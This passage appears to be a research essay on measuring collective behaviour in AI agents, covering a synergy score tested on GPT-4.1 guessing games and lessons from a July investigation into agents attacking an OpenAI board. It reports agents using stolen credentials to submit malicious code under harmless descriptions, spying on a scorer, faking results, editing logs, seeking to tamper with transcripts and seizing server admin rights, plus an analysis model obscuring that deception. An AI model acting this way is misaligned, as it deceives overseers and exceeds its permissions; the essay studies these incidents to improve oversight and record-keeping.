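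This differs from emergence through interaction, as a settled convention shows. If 24 agents all switch together between DONE and CLOSED every day, the group's label today predicts tomorrow's perfectly, but so does each agent's, so S = 1 − 24 = −23. If they never switch, there is no uncertainty to reduce, so S is zero. A low score is therefore not evidence against a convention, because, as Riedl and Rosas point out, perfectly synchronised or cloned parts can provide only redundant information.

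Riedl tested the score on a guessing game. Ten GPT-4.1 agents each chose a number, and the sum had to match a hidden target. They couldn't communicate, didn't know the size of the group, and learned only whether the sum was too high or too low. If all ten raise their guesses by 5, the sum jumps by 50, so identical agents tend to overshoot in both directions. Riedl ran 200 groups with plain instructions, 200 with a persona for each agent, and 200 with personas and an instruction to think about what the others might do.

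To estimate what a group without coordination would score, Riedl shuffled the data in two ways. One shuffle broke the link between agents and their behaviour over time, and the other shifted each agent's record in time so that it no longer lined up with the rest. About 3.5% of groups scored significantly higher than the shuffled data, which is below the roughly 5% expected by chance. The evidence of coordination was very strong when Riedl pooled all the groups, presumably because many of them scored slightly higher than the shuffled data. The method may therefore support a claim about hundreds of groups taken together, but it can't identify which groups are more than the sum of their parts.

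The results also depended on the measure. The evidence for a positive score was strongest in groups given plain instructions and weakest in groups told to think about the others. However, the behaviour of three agents together helped to predict the group's next error only in the groups told to think about the others, which Riedl describes as the real collectives. Redundancy lowers the score, so better alignment in these groups may have hidden some synergy. Even in these groups, three agents predicted no more than the best pair among them. All three kinds of group solved the task about equally often.

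A researcher has to choose what counts as a part, which outcome to predict, how far ahead to look and how to define redundancy, because the theory doesn't specify these. The full decomposition becomes unmanageable with six or more parts, and the data become too sparse with even fewer. Ten agents with two possible actions each have 1,024 joint states, but a 15-round game can produce at most 15 of them. Small samples also tend to inflate estimates of information, so Riedl applied several corrections and limited some tests to pairs.

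Even a reliable positive score would not show that agents influenced one another through messages, since the agents in the guessing game sent none. An outside signal that they all receive, such as a change to Moltbook's checklist, could also coordinate agents. The score also does not distinguish a norm from a division of labour, or show that agents think of themselves as a group. Riedl notes that synergy occurs in very simple systems and does not indicate sophisticated thought or consciousness.

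### Lessons from the July investigation

Wijk and colleagues had trouble measuring group behaviour even though they had far better data than anyone has had for Moltbook, including agents' unedited reasoning. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words long, and OpenAI gave them about $400,000 in computing credits to analyse them.

The choice of transcripts made a large difference. OpenAI first supplied about 285, found by searching for signs of the intrusion. Later checks showed that these covered only about 30% of the relevant activity. The investigators then asked for a broader set, and OpenAI supplied every transcript it could find that mentioned the board's address. The broader set removed most of the bias towards dramatic cases, but it left out agents that never found the board, so the data can't show how the agents that joined differed from the rest of the tens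 of thousands OpenAI had launched.

To check for gaps, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and tried to identify who wrote each one. They traced 93 to the exact actions that produced them, identified the likely author of six more, and couldn't identify an author for the last one. They concluded that the agents in their set wrote well over 95% of the messages, though one failure in 100 is also compatible with a true figure of about 95%.

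The investigators sorted messages with patterns that matched the opening tag. This method is quick and easy to repeat, but its categories suit a study of work better than a study of norms. Warnings, thanks, apologies and replies all counted as "information-sharing or ideas". The message that pressed KAM1196A to keep its promise had a reply tag, so it would fall into that category too. The patterns also performed poorly on unusual messages. One set was meant to find reports from scripts that agents left running to spy on the scorer. It matched 351 messages, and the investigators expect that most were false alarms.

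The investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to analyse behaviour that no pattern could capture. Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. For example, when one agent used stolen login details to submit malicious code with a harmless-sounding description, Sol's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. Analysis agents also made mistakes unrelated to viewpoint. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators checked what they could of the analysis, which ran to more than a thousand pages.

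They also had no access to the research model that ran about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it. They therefore couldn't run the most useful experiments, such as removing the messages from an agent's peers and replaying its decision to join the attack.

### Errors in labels and reasons

Researchers now routinely use one model to label what other models write, but small error rates can make a count of rare events badly wrong. Suppose 500 of 100,000 messages are rebukes, and a model recognises 90% of rebukes but also wrongly flags 2% of everything else. It will flag 450 real rebukes and 1,990 other messages, so fewer than one in five flagged messages is a rebuke. In July, a search for agents that had thought of alerting people returned ten cases, of which only three to six were real.

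The definition given to the model can affect the results as much as the model's accuracy. Under a narrow definition, at least 20% of the agents in the July data showed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. Earlier estimates that used looser criteria were around 50%. Researchers can limit problems with both the definition and the model's accuracy by having people label a random sample of messages, including some the model did not flag, and by publishing the definition along with the error rates.

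Random labelling mistakes usually make differences between groups harder to detect, but a labeller biased towards one group can make a difference appear where none exists. Hiding the agents' names and model families before labelling would help, as would comparing labels from models made by different companies.

Even accurate labels of agents' stated motives don't show why the agents acted. In Cassel and colleagues' experiments, Claude said it was sharing for efficiency, but its choices varied with the name on the request. The better test is to remove the stated reason. If an agent says it is helping so the team can learn about the scorer, a researcher can tell it that the team already knows and see whether it still helps.

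### What to record

Most of these tests are impossible to run afterwards unless someone kept the right records.

| To test for | Keep a record of |
|---|---|
| A convention | what each model version chooses alone, and every choice in each separate group |
| A norm | who read each rule and rebuke, including agents that ignored them, and every later chance to break the rule |
| Shared identity | the names and labels the agent saw, the cost of helping, and refusals as well as help given |
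| A collective self-narrative | the full context at each step, every change to an agent's notes, and every restart |

All four also require the exact time of each action. The July transcripts had only start and end times, so Wijk and colleagues estimated the rest from moments when an agent happened to see a clock. Half of the estimates they could check were within about 12 seconds, but the worst was about nine hours off. An error that large could make a copy appear to come before the invention.

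A platform like Moltbook should also record which model and instruction files each agent uses, when a person prompts it or posts through its account, and when the platform changes its own rules. Researchers would not have to guess from posting times who wrote a post. An agent's context can contain users' emails and other private data, so outside researchers may need supervised access instead of public files. A laboratory should keep the model securely, in a form that investigators can run, along with transcripts of agents that did not take part.

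The agents must not be able to alter any of these records. On OpenAI's board, some agents edited the log files they could reach, but this did not affect the transcripts, which OpenAI recorded separately. However, at least 96 transcripts contain results that agents had faked before the system recorded them. The board's own contents were more exposed, because by 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied them, agents had gained administrator rights over the servers that stored them. The investigators think it unlikely that agents changed much, but they could not rule it out.
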